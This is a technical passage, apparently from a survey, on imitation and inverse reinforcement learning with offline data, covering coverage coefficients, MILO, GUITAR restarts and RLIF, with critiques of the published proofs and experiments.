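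These tests suit the method because Pan and colleagues built each dataset by mixing pairs from two stages of one agent's training, exactly as the model assumes. Real demonstrators make different kinds of mistakes. The theorem on recovering the optimal policy also assumes that every policy the learner might choose visits only pairs that appear in the demonstrations, a much stronger requirement than covering the expert. It requires f to be below 1 so that the reward stays finite, but the method for estimating expertise assumes that some pairs are certainly optimal (f = 1), so the two assumptions cannot both hold exactly.

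## Learning the dynamics from offline data

A learner that uses the offline data only to estimate transitions does not need to screen out wrong actions, because even a bad action provides accurate evidence about its effects. In the running example, the 675 wrong actions in the pool are bad labels for behavioral cloning, but in a table of transition frequencies they fill the rows for the wrong actions and leave the row for the expert's action unchanged.

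*DexDICE* (2026) says that offline imitation methods use data from weaker policies because it contains this transition information. *Value from Observations* (2025) considers expert recordings that contain states but no actions, as in a video. Cloning is then impossible, and the learner needs other data to learn which actions produce the state changes it sees. Its performance still depends on the quality and distribution of that data.

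Wrong actions are harmless only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the action and its outcome. Suppose operators push gently whenever they feel that a part is loose, but the log contains only camera images. A model fitted to this log would predict that gentle pushes lead to loose parts. A neural network may also predict the results of the expert's actions less accurately if most of its training data cover other actions.

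### MILO in three steps

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, by Chang, Uehara and colleagues, develops this idea into an algorithm called MILO. MILO takes N expert pairs and M offline transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The theory uses costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the imitation gap is the learner's expected cost minus the expert's.

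1. Fit a model P̂ of the transitions to the offline data. In a finite task, P̂(s′|s,a) is essentially the fraction of times that s′ followed the pair (s,a).
2. Give each pair a penalty b(s,a) = H · min{σ(s,a), 2}. Here σ(s,a) is an upper bound on the model's error at that pair, meaning the sum over all s′ of |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|. In a finite task, σ is roughly √(|S|/n) for a pair that appears n times.
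3. Choose the policy π that minimises

max over f of { average of f + b over the pairs π visits in the model − average of f over the expert pairs }

In the third step, f ranges over a class F of possible cost functions, and the maximum selects the one under which the learner does worst relative to the expert. If no f in F separates the two, their occupancies are indistinguishable using F. The penalty is a form of pessimism that steers the policy away from state-action pairs where the model may be wrong. The learner practices only in the model and never uses the offline actions as labels.

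The theoretical penalty is extremely conservative. With 1,000 states, four actions, 100 steps and a 1% failure probability, a state-action pair with 100 samples has a penalty of about 190, although the total cost of an episode is at most 100. The penalty falls to 1 only after about 3.5 million samples. The formula allows for 1,000 possible next states, even if only two or three ever occur. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues instead train several neural networks and base the penalty on the largest disagreement between the networks' predictions.

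### One term for each dataset

The guarantee assumes that the learner's classes contain the expert's policy, the true cost function and the true transitions. With high probability,

imitation gap ≤ 2H · √(log(2|F|/δ)/(2N)) + 8H² · E_(d^E)[min{σ(s,a), 1}]

The first term depends only on the expert data and grows linearly with H. The second is the model's uncertainty, averaged over the pairs that the expert visits. In a finite task, leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

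H² · ( √(C_B|S|²|A|/M) + C_B|S||A|/M )

The second part in the brackets is of lower order because it shrinks as 1/M. Both parts depend on C_B and M only through the ratio M/C_B, which is also the number of expert samples that the offline data added to the expected counts in the pool. If C_B doubles, the learner therefore needs twice as much offline data for the same error bound. At the C_B of about 194 from the earlier 50-step example, the bound requires about 194 times as many transitions as it would if the expert had produced them.

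In the task with 1,000 states, four actions and 100 steps, reducing the expert term to 10 takes 400,000 expert pairs, or 4,000 episodes. At C_B = 4, reducing the offline term to 10 takes 16 trillion transitions, or 160 billion episodes. The earlier formula for pessimistic value iteration, which applies to offline reinforcement learning with rewards, gives 40 million episodes for the same gap. The two formulas differ by a factor of |S||A|, partly because MILO's proof bounds the error in the whole next-state distribution so that the bound holds for every cost function. The factor |A| is avoidable if the expert is deterministic, because the average then includes only one action per state.

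Chang and colleagues compare MILO's expert term with an older guarantee for cloning that grows as H². MILO's advantage is much smaller against the newer cloning bound of Foster and colleagues. Ignoring constants, that bound gives a gap of 10 with about 14,000 expert episodes when the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same rule at every step, as MILO's policies do. For gaps below about 3, cloning needs fewer expert episodes than MILO, because its bound shrinks as 1/N while MILO's expert term shrinks as 1/√N.

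### Why covering the expert's path is enough

The proof has four steps:

1. A model error at one pair can distort the estimated future cost by at most H times σ, and the penalty is at least that large. A policy's penalised cost in the model is therefore never below its true cost.
2. The learner chose the policy with the smallest penalised mismatch, and the expert's policy was one of the candidates. The learner's mismatch is thus no larger than the mismatch of the expert's own policy when it runs in the model.
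3. With a perfect model and unlimited expert data, the expert's policy would have no mismatch. With a learned model, its mismatch builds up from one-step errors, and the proof adds these up along the path that the expert takes in the real task. The model can therefore be wrong elsewhere without loosening the bound.
4. The change of measure then moves the average from the expert's path to the data. Since σ² is about |S|/(M·d^B) for each pair,

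E_(d^E)[σ] ≤ √(E_(d^E)[σ²]) ≲ √( C_B · Σ_(s,a) d^B(s,a) · |S|/(M·d^B(s,a)) ) = √(C_B|S|²|A|/M)

The coefficient ends up under the square root because the change of measure applies to σ², which shrinks as 1/M.

The third step of the published proof contains a mistake. The step bounds the total penalised cost of an episode by H(2H+1), and multiplying out the resulting expression gives a factor of about 2H³, where the paper has 3H² + H. The offline term may therefore need another factor of H, which would not change how it depends on C_B and M.

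A similar method without the penalty shows what the penalty contributes. Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, prove that

imitation gap ≤ 2ε_s/(1−γ) + 2C·ε_T/(1−γ)²

where ε_s is the sampling error from the expert data and ε_T is the model's average error on the offline data. The quadratic dependence on the horizon again falls on the model, which the learner can improve with cheap data. But C is the largest ratio over all policies, because nothing in this version stops the learner from choosing a policy that exploits the model's mistakes. With γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.001 and C = 4, the second term is already 80, when the largest possible return is 100. In their practical algorithm, Park and Yang also penalise uncertainty.

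### Experiments on five simulated robots

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five MuJoCo tasks, each with a million offline samples from a behaviour policy whose return was 25% to 66% of the expert's. They drew very few state-action pairs at random from 100 expert episodes, and only 100 pairs for Humanoid, a simulated walking person. MILO came close to the expert on three tasks, and on all five it beat behaviour cloning on the expert data alone and on the pooled data. Removing the penalty generally made MILO worse.

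Chang and colleagues deliberately used few expert pairs. They report that a single full expert episode is often enough for cloning to work on these tasks, so they thinned the data until cloning performed poorly. With an episode's worth of expert pairs, MILO also reached expert level on the two robots where it had fallen short.

They then replaced the offline data with data from weaker policies. The table gives MILO's return as a fraction of the expert's. The middle dataset comes from policies that earned about 12% of the expert's return on Hopper and about 25% on the other robots.

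| Robot | Original policy's return | MILO, original data | MILO, weaker policy | MILO, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25% | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 45% | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 66% | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 40% | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 46% | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Chang and colleagues present this as a test of coverage, but they used the behaviour policy's return as a stand-in for measuring coverage directly. Return does not always track coverage. A policy that runs well with a different gait from the expert's earns a high return but may never visit the expert's states. In Li and colleagues' noisy-expert data, by contrast, a third of the episodes consisted of random actions, yet C_B was at most 1.5.

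The differences between robots suggest that return is a poor substitute. Data from policies with about a quarter of the expert's return were almost as good as the original data on Ant but useless on HalfCheetah. One possible reason is that HalfCheetah is rewarded for running fast and its speed is part of the state, so a slow policy may never reach the states the expert usually visits. Results with random data also varied greatly between training runs. On Ant, they averaged 0.21 with a spread of 0.52.

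The experiments also do not fully separate the effect of learning the dynamics from the effect of copying actions. MILO's policy was initialised with one round of behaviour cloning on the offline data, so a weaker behaviour policy also gave it a worse starting point.

### Recovering the expert's rewards offline

A learner can also use transition data to infer the expert's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, so recent theoretical work aims to recover the whole set of compatible rewards. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study how much of this set a learner can recover from expert episodes and episodes of a behaviour policy.

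Lazzati and colleagues assume that in every state the expert visits, the behaviour policy sometimes takes the expert's action. Since both policies start from the same states, the behaviour policy then reaches every state-action pair that the expert does, so C_B is finite in a finite task. They call this assumption useful but not strictly necessary, because a learner could pool the two datasets, though this would complicate the analysis.

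Data that cover the expert's behavior are still not enough to recover the whole set of rewards compatible with it. Suppose the expert always takes the left of two doors, which leads to a room with a reward of 1, and a candidate reward function gives 2 to some other room. The candidate is compatible with the expert's choice only if the right door does not lead to that other room. If nobody in the data opened the right door, the learner cannot know whether it does. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the best a learner can do is to bound the set between a smaller set and a larger one. The smaller set contains the rewards that are compatible under every transition model that fits the data, and the larger set contains those that are compatible under at least one. In this example, the candidate is only in the larger set. If the doors always lead to the same rooms, a single suboptimal demonstration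 that opens the right door could show whether the candidate is compatible.

Data on wrong actions is therefore useful. With data from a deterministic expert alone, every reward in the inner bracket gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This rules out explanations in which the expert accepts less reward now for more later, such as pausing to adjust its grip before inserting a part, so the method comes close to cloning. Knowing where one other action leads is enough to allow such an explanation, provided it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

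The number of expert episodes in their theorems does not depend on the desired accuracy, because the learner only has to see each of the expert's states once. If one of these states occurs in 1% of episodes, about 460 episodes include it with 99% probability. The requirement for behaviour data is stricter. The number of behaviour episodes must grow with 1/p to guarantee that the inner bracket contains only compatible rewards and the outer bracket contains all of them. Here p is the lowest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any pair on the expert's path at a given step. The value of 1/p is never less than C_B and can be much greater. For example, if the behaviour policy is the expert itself and its rarest pair has a probability of 0.1%, C_B is 1 but 1/p is 1,000.

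Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study a log in which the behaviour policy chooses the actions but an expert comments on every state. The comment is either the action the expert would take or a yes or no to the recorded action. For rewards that are accurate to within ε along the expert's path, their method needs about

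H³ · S · C* · log 𝒩 / ε²

episodes, where S is the number of states and log 𝒩 measures how many reward functions the learner considers (at most about S, up to logarithms). Here C* compares the expert with the behaviour policy and averages the ratio over states and steps instead of taking the largest. It is still infinite if the data miss a single pair on the expert's path. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the general problem that grows linearly with C*. As with MILO, doubling the coefficient doubles the amount of data.

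Lazzati and colleagues object to the target in this work, which requires the expert to be optimal even in states it never reaches. As a result, the learned rewards make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the behaviour policy is close enough to the expert. Yet a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes the expert exactly optimal without any knowledge of the transitions. Huang and colleagues used almost the same reward for the table leg. But such a reward contains no information beyond the recorded actions, so it cannot explain why the expert chose them.

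### Collecting the transitions through interaction

If the learner can practise in the real task, it can gather the transitions it needs instead of relying on a log. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse a method of this kind called MB-AIL. The learner has N expert episodes and never sees a reward. In each of K rounds it does the following:

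1. It runs its current policy for one episode and adds the transitions to its data.
2. It updates a reward function that scores the expert's episodes above those of its own past policies.
3. It keeps every transition model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one.
4. It picks the policy and the model from this set that together promise the highest return.

The last step is the opposite of MILO's penalty. An optimistic learner seeks out situations where some plausible model predicts a high return, and the next episode shows whether the prediction was right. A learner with only logged data cannot test the prediction, so it has to avoid those situations.

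If an episode's total reward is at most 1, the leading terms of the two requirements are

N ≈ σ_E² · log|𝓡| / ε² expert episodes

K ≈ σ² · (d · log|𝓟| + log|𝓡|) / ε² practice episodes

Here 𝓡 and 𝓟 are the classes of rewards and transition models, σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return, and σ² is the largest variance of the return for any policy the learner might use. The eluder dimension d describes how many unexpected observations the learner can encounter before it can identify the model. No concentrability coefficient appears because the learner gets coverage by collecting its own data.

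Li and colleagues also prove that any learner needs at least on the order of σ_E²/ε² demonstrations and σ²·(log|𝓟|)²·exp(−N)/ε² practice episodes, where N is the number of demonstrations. They conclude that MB-AIL needs close to the optimal number of practice episodes when demonstrations are scarce. The factor exp(−N) severely limits this conclusion, since ten more demonstrations lower the practice bound by a factor of about 22,000. A second practice bound in the same theorem shrinks more slowly with N, but it becomes weaker as the required accuracy increases.

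These results also suggest when matching occupancies is better than cloning. Cloning a deterministic expert only requires getting the actions right, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/ε even if the environment is very random. MB-AIL has to match how often the expert visits each state-action pair, which is random, so the number it needs grows as 1/ε². But MB-AIL searches over rewards instead of policies, so it can need far fewer demonstrations if there are few plausible rewards, and it needs none if there is only one. Cloning is better for a simple, deterministic expert in a complicated, random environment.

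On three MuJoCo robots with 64 expert episodes each, the average returns were:

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

OPT-AIL is an adversarial method that does not learn a transition model. Learning a model made little difference on the first two robots but a very large difference on Humanoid. The cloning scores are surprisingly low for 64 episodes. Wang and colleagues reached an expert-level score on Walker2d by cloning only five expert episodes, so the cloning baseline here may not have been well tuned.

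Practice may be unnecessary if the expert's behaviour is varied enough. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a lower bound for purely offline imitation and shows that it no longer applies under a coverage condition on the expert data. This condition uses a ratio inverted relative to C_B, dividing how often the learner's candidate policies visit a state by how often the expert does, so the expert must visit every state the learner might reach. For an optimal expert, the amount of expert data in the resulting guarantee grows with the fourth power of this coefficient, so doubling the coefficient requires 16 times as much data.

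## Starting practice from offline states in inverse reinforcement learning

A learner that can practise still has to find the states worth practising in. If its simulator can start an episode in any chosen state, the learner can take those states from recordings, which then need to cover only states, not actions.

Most work on such restarts treats inverse reinforcement learning as a game between a reward function and a policy. Write J(π, r) for the expected total reward of policy π under the reward function r, and π_E for the expert. The learner looks for the policy that solves

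min over π of max over r of { J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) }

For a given policy, the inner maximum is the largest amount by which the policy falls short of the expert under any reward function in a class 𝓡. If 𝓡 contains the true reward function, the imitation gap cannot exceed this maximum, so the learner can reduce the gap without seeing any rewards.

Training alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. The reward update searches for rewards that the expert earns but the learner's policies so far do not. The policy update then improves the policy under these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the block-sorting robot drops red blocks into the right-hand bin, the reward update can favour red blocks in the left-hand bin, where the expert puts them, and the robot then practises putting them there. Because the reward update compares the expert's behaviour with the learner's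 own episodes, errors that build up over an episode show up during training.

### Why restarts shorten the search

The policy update can take a very large number of episodes. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a tree of states in which the learner moves left or right at each step and only the leaves can carry a reward. The expert always goes left. Suppose the current reward function gives 1 at the expert's leaf and, by mistake, at one other leaf. A tree with 20 steps has about a million leaves, so a learner that starts at the top and moves at random finds a reward about once in 500,000 episodes. The next reward update may move the mistaken reward to a different leaf, and the learner then has to search again.

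Most of this search is unnecessary, because the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each reward function. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore restart the learner in states from the expert's demonstrations. In the tree, it can start one step above the expert's leaf, where trying both actions shows that going left earns the reward. It then starts two steps above the leaf, tries both actions there, and continues with what it has already learned. Twenty such stages take 40 short trials. Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions the usual approach needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, while their algorithms need only a polynomial number per round.

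A learner that practises only from expert states may get little practice in the states its own earlier mistakes lead to. Swamy and colleagues show that in the worst case, the errors of their two basic algorithms again grow with the square of the horizon. Their practical method, FILTER, which mixes expert restarts with ordinary starts, learned more efficiently than standard inverse reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks.

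### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The guarantees for expert restarts assume that the expert is realizable, meaning that the learner can in principle follow the expert's path. This assumption often fails in practice. A self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver, and a humanoid robot cannot make every movement that a person can. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies which states the learner should practise from in this case.

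Without further assumptions, no efficient method exists when the policy class does not contain the expert, according to a theorem by Jia and colleagues. For a task with 20 steps, there is a class of about a million policies for which any learner needs on the order of a million queries to come within 1/4 of the optimum. This holds even if the learner can query the expert's long-run value of any action in any state.

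The main obstacle here is computation, not a shortage of expert data. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method called STILE whose error from limited expert data grows only linearly with the horizon, but it has to compare every pair of policies. A class of 5,000 policies has about 12.5 million pairs, and a neural network can represent vastly more than 5,000 policies.

Their additional assumption limits the policy completeness error. Let ρ be the distribution of restart states and Π the learner's class of policies, and let A(s,a) be the advantage of action a over the current policy π under the reward function r. Then

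ε_Π = max over π in Π and r in 𝓡 of { E_(s∼ρ)[max_a A(s,a)] − max over π′ in Π of E_(s∼ρ, a∼π′)[A(s,a)] }

This error measures how much more a learner could improve on the current policy by choosing the best action separately in every state than by using the best policy in Π. It is zero if Π always contains a policy that achieves the full improvement.

For example, suppose a part lies on the left in half of all episodes and on the right in the other half, and the robot's camera images look the same in both cases. Each episode has one decision, and reaching to the correct side earns a reward of 1. If the current policy always reaches left, choosing the best action in each state would gain 0.5 on average. No policy in the robot's class improves on always reaching left, so ε_Π is 0.5. The expert can see the part and earns 1, while the robot earns 0.5, so ε_Π equals the imitation gap in this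 example.

ε_Π can be small even when the learner does not copy the expert's actions. A robot arm with a shorter reach than the expert's may have to approach a part from another direction, but this adds nothing to ε_Π if it works equally well.

### GUITAR

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call their algorithm GUITAR, for "guiding imitaters with arbitrary resets". It takes N expert pairs and M offline pairs, and each round works as follows:

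1. For every candidate reward function, the learner computes the average reward over the expert pairs minus the average over its own pairs. It then moves gradually towards functions that separate the two well over all the rounds so far, using an update rule called online mirror descent.
2. It starts in recorded states from the last step of an episode and finds the rule in Π that earns the most reward there.
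3. It moves back one step at a time. At each step it starts in states recorded at that step, compares the available actions, and finishes each episode with the rules it has already found for later steps.

The last two items form an older algorithm, policy search by dynamic programming. It turns one long search into H short ones, where H is the number of steps. In the theory, the learner draws its restart states uniformly from the pooled data. The reward update uses only the expert pairs, so the offline data affect where the learner practises but not what it tries to match.

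With unlimited expert data and restarts from expert states only, the guarantee is

imitation gap ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε_opt + H·√(ln|𝓡|/n)

ε_opt is the gap between the result of each policy search and the best result, and n is the number of rounds. More practice shrinks the last two terms, while the first comes from the limited policy class.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the ε_Π term grows only linearly with the horizon H. But each reward is at most 1, so the gap can never exceed H, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1. They also suggest setting ε_opt to 1/H. This makes the middle term equal to H, which is linear but already as large as the maximum gap, so a useful guarantee requires a considerably more accurate search.

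### When offline states improve the guarantee

Theorem E.5 in the same paper covers finite data. It assumes a perfect policy search, so ε_opt is zero. With probability at least 1−δ, and leaving out constants,

imitation gap ≤ H · min{ ε_Π(1 + √(K/N)), C_B·ε_Π(1 + √(K/(N+M))) } + H·√(ln(|𝓡|/δ)/N) + H·√(ln|𝓡|/n)

where K = ln(|Π||𝓡|/δ) is the log size of the policy and reward classes, and ε_Π refers to the pooled restart states. The proof needs C_B only as a ratio over states.

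The minimum contains an expert branch, which ignores the offline data, and an offline branch, which benefits from the larger pool but pays a factor of C_B. The offline branch is smaller when

C_B(1 + √(K/(N+M))) < 1 + √(K/N)

The completeness error cancels because both branches contain it. Corollary 5.1 in the paper gives a sufficient condition for offline data to help, using the same quantities (N, M, K and a coverage ratio), but its ratio measures coverage of a different policy.

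For example, K = 20 corresponds to about 5,000 policies and 1,000 reward functions with a 1% failure probability.

| Expert pairs | Offline pairs | C_B must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 1.27 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | Unlimited | 1.045 |

These limits are strict. If the behaviour policy never returns to the expert's path after leaving it in a 50-step task, it must match the expert's action at more than 99.5% of steps to keep the ratio over states below 1.27. The running example meets the limits because its ratio over states is 1, even though its ratio over pairs is 4.

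The condition gets stricter with more expert data because extra restart states reduce only the sampling error, √(K/N), while C_B multiplies the whole branch. If the sampling error is already small, even a slight mismatch between the two occupancies adds more error than the extra states remove. By contrast, under the exchange rate N + M/C_B, offline data helps whenever C_B is finite.

Offline data do not reduce the guarantee's ln(|𝓡|/δ) term, which comes from estimating the expert's average rewards and can be reduced only with more expert data. With 100 expert pairs, 100 steps and the 1,000 reward functions above, this term is about 34, while the largest possible gap is 100.

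### Problems with the proof

The condition compares two upper bounds, so offline states do not necessarily harm learning when it fails. A behaviour policy with C_B = 4 over states could still speed up learning considerably.

Cancelling ε_Π is also questionable, because the natural alternative to pooling is to restart from expert states alone, and the completeness error then refers only to those states. Pooling can lower the error if the learner lacks good actions in the expert's states but has them in the offline states. In the example with 100 expert and 900 offline pairs, halving the error would double the limit on C_B to about 2.5. But if the offline data include awkward states that the expert avoids, pooling can raise the error and fail to improve the bound even when C_B is below the limit.

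The expert branch has a more serious problem. One line of the proof sets the average over the pool equal to the expert average plus the offline average, leaving out the weights α and 1−α. With the weights restored, an average error of ε_Π over the pool guarantees only that the average error over the expert's states is at most ε_Π/α, so the expert branch needs an extra factor of 1/α = (N+M)/N. With 100 expert and 900 offline pairs, that factor is 10.

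Useless offline data can weaken GUITAR's guarantee, although the minimum as printed suggests they cannot, because it omits the missing factor. GUITAR would start nine out of ten practice episodes from those data, and its guarantee could be ten times weaker than with expert restarts alone.

Using the pooled coefficient, C_mix, fixes this step. The error term in the proof is never negative, so its average over the expert's states is at most C_mix times its average over the pool, and C_mix never exceeds C_B or 1/α. Replacing C_B with C_mix in the benefit condition raises the limit on C_B in this example from 1.27 to about 1.31. An engineer can also choose the proportions of restarts regardless of how much data there is of each kind. If half of all practice episodes start in expert states, the coefficient is at most 2, whatever the offline data contain.

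Another step in the proof treats a bound on the average error as if it bounded the error in every state, which makes the sampling error look far too small. For example, suppose a one-step task has a million equally common states, each with one right action. If the learner can choose its action freely in each state, ε_Π is zero. Practice from 1,000 expert states teaches it nothing about the remaining states, which make up at least 99.9% of the total. If the true reward function is the only candidate, the printed bound is about 0.07 at 99% confidence, but the actual gap can be almost 1.

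The error in a single state can be as large as H. Allowing for this replaces the sampling error ε_Π·√(K/N) with H·√(K/(2N)), and the benefit condition becomes

C_mix(ε_Π + H·√(K/(2(N+M)))) < ε_Π + H·√(K/(2N))

if ε_Π is the same for both kinds of restart. The corrected guarantee needs much more data before it says anything, but it is also much more favourable to offline states. Take 100 steps, K = 20, ε_Π = 0.1, a million expert pairs and nine million offline pairs. The printed condition requires C_B to be below 1.003, while the corrected one allows about 2.4. The theorem's main idea survives, but its thresholds should not guide decisions about data.

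### Covering the best policy the learner can follow

Theorem E.5 measures how well the offline data cover the expert, while Corollary 5.1 measures how well they cover the best realizable policy, π*, the policy in Π that does best in the game against the worst-case reward function. If the learner cannot reach some of the expert's states, practising there helps little, and data from a policy with the same limitations will not contain those states either. The coverage ratio for the expert is then infinite, even though the data may show exactly what the learner can achieve.

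The gap splits into two parts:

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) = [J(π_E, r) − J(π*, r)] + [J(π*, r) − J(π, r)]

The first bracket compares the expert with the best policy available, so practice cannot remove it. The second bracket depends on the learner's errors in the states that π* visits, by Kakade and Langford's identity. An earlier version of the paper considers the ideal case of unlimited expert data, perfectly learned rewards and restarts that follow the occupancy of π* exactly. The gap is then at most the loss in the first bracket plus H²·ε_opt. The completeness error disappears because π* belongs to Π, so the policy search already competes with it.

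The finite-data proof still uses the expert, so it does not establish the corollary's version with π*. The expert branch assumes that expert restarts cover the target policy perfectly, but expert states may cover π* badly or not at all. This gives a stronger reason to use offline states than the printed theorem does.

### Blocked mazes and altered bodies

In experiments, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compare three methods that differ only in where practice starts. MM, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, starts from the task's usual initial states, FILTER starts from expert states, and GUITAR starts from offline states. The theorem is about pooling the data, but GUITAR does not restart from the pooled data in these tests.

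In one task, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a small maze with two corridors. The expert takes the top corridor, which is blocked for the learner, so the learner must take the bottom one. The expert earns a reward of 1.0, and the learner can earn at most 0.9. The expert and offline datasets contain 100,000 pairs each. Of the three methods, only GUITAR solved the maze over ten training runs.

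The design helped GUITAR in several ways. The offline data came from an agent trained on the learner's own version of the maze. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues treat this agent as the best realizable policy, which gives a coverage ratio of 1, the most favourable case. The reward function used only the robot's horizontal position, because a reward based on its full position could have penalised the only open route. The cloning baselines were trained on either the expert data alone or both datasets. A clone trained on the offline data alone would have been harder to beat, since those data already show how to solve the task.

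A milder version leaves the maze open but ends the learner's episodes after 50 steps, before it can reach the second half. The offline data come from the expert's policy, stopped at the same point. GUITAR again learned faster than FILTER, which spends part of its practice on states the learner can never reach, but GUITAR's lead was smaller than in the blocked maze.

Another set of experiments changed the learner's body. The four-legged robot had leg segments 38% larger than the expert's and a different range of joint angles. A simulated humanoid had similar changes. FILTER could not run because placing the learner in the expert's recorded positions would have deformed its body. GUITAR restarted from 100,000 pairs recorded from a good policy for the altered body and learned faster than MM.

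A harder experiment in an appendix uses less than one full episode of expert data. Its offline data come from an expert policy that sometimes takes random actions. The simulator also cannot start in arbitrary states, so the learner reaches its practice states by first running a cloned policy, trained on the expert data for FILTER and on the pooled data for GUITAR.

These improvised restarts improved inverse reinforcement learning where the clone performed well, but made no visible difference on the humanoid, where it performed poorly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues estimate coverage from the clone's return, which calls for the same caution as in Chang and colleagues' tests of MILO.

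Full coverage may not be necessary. In two larger mazes, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues separated the demonstrations shorter than 500 steps from the rest. Restarting from the short ones alone worked about as well as restarting from all of them, while restarting from the long ones alone failed. The short demonstrations were more concentrated near the goals. States near a goal are hard to reach by chance, as in Kakade and Langford's row of states, so they are probably the most valuable places to start. A concentrability coefficient defined as a largest ratio does not distinguish a gap in coverage near the goal from an equally large gap in an easy corridor.

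### Pessimism and interventions in place of restarts

Restarts are rarely possible on real hardware. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, since nobody can place it in mid-air halfway through the movement. They therefore use pessimism to keep the learner near the expert's states. Their method, HyIRL, updates the policy with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the expert's data and all the data the learner has collected so far.

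In the tree, the expert data contain no move to the right. A pessimistic algorithm assigns such moves the lowest possible value, so the learner goes left without exploring the million leaves. Unlike restarts, this requires the expert's actions. The learner still runs its policy in the real task, so it can find and correct errors that build up.

Adding expert data to the learner's practice data helps on its own. Wu and colleagues found that a standard algorithm with this addition reached 90% of the expert's return on four simulated robots after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 practice steps each. Without the expert data, it was slower on all four, and on three it had not reached that level after 200 to 438 rounds. But the addition alone does not prevent a long search in a task like the tree, because the learner may still have to try unfamiliar actions to find out that they are bad. Ren, Swamy and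 colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also train on a mixture of expert data and the learner's own, and offer versions with and without a learned model of the transitions.

The learner can also do without a reward function inferred from demonstrations if an expert can watch the robot practise. In DAgger, the best-known interactive method, the expert provides the right action for states that the learner reaches. In its variant HG-DAgger, the expert can take over control. Both methods train the learner to copy the expert's corrections, so a poor expert produces a poor policy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the timing of the interventions. It assigns a reward of −1 to a step that leads to an intervention and 0 to every other step, and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that avoids interventions. The expert therefore needs to recognise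 mistakes but does not have to know how to correct them well.

The table gives average scores for the weakest experts that Luo and colleagues tested, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Expert's level | DAgger | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random interventions | RLIF, informed interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | About 10 | 9 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walker2d | About 20 | 12 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
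| Hopper | About 15 | 20 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

The informed interventions explain much of RLIF's advantage. A simulated expert usually stepped in when a separate value function rated the robot's action as clearly worse than the expert's own. This value function could be a much better guide than the expert's actions, so it gave the learner information that the corrections did not contain. RLIF did worse when Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate. With a strong expert on Walker2d, a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions scored slightly higher than RLIF (113 to 109).

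The timing of human operators' interventions was also useful on a real robot arm. After six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes, RLIF succeeded every time at inserting a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded 95% of the time at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds.

Coverage still matters in the theory of RLIF. The number of samples that Luo and colleagues need to find a nearly optimal policy for the intervention rewards is at most on the order of

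S · C*_exp / ((1−γ)³ε²)

where S is the number of states, ε is the permitted loss and C*_exp is a concentrability coefficient for the intervening expert. An expert whose own actions are poor can therefore still be useful, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the coefficient.

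## Coverage measures less strict than the largest ratio

The concentrability coefficient C_B is often infinite in continuous tasks, even when the data are clearly useful. Suppose an expert and the operators recorded in a log push a part with normally distributed forces that have the same mean, with standard deviations of 1.1 newtons for the expert and 1 newton for the operators. The ratio of the expert's density to the operators' is below 2 for 99.4% of the expert's pushes, but it grows without limit for extreme pushes, so C_B, the largest ratio, is infinite. C_B is also infinite if the expert always pushes with exactly 2 newtons and the log contains only pushes of 1.9 and 2.1 newtons, and clipping it does not help in this case.

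Several other measures are finite in cases like these, but they either require errors at different pairs to be linked or give a weaker bound when errors are very small.

### Feature directions instead of pairs

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, Chang and colleagues extend MILO to continuous tasks by describing each pair with a list of features φ(s,a). They assume that the next state is a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise. The same coefficients then determine the predictions for all pairs, so data on one pair provide information about others. Instead of C_B, their guarantee uses the relative condition number:

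κ = max over x of E_(d^E)[(x·φ(s,a))²] / E_(d^B)[(x·φ(s,a))²]

The vector x is a direction in the space of features, and x·φ is the sum of the features weighted by x. The ratio compares how far the expert's pairs and the data extend in that direction. Since (x·φ)² is never negative, the usual change of measure applies to it, so κ is at most C_B.

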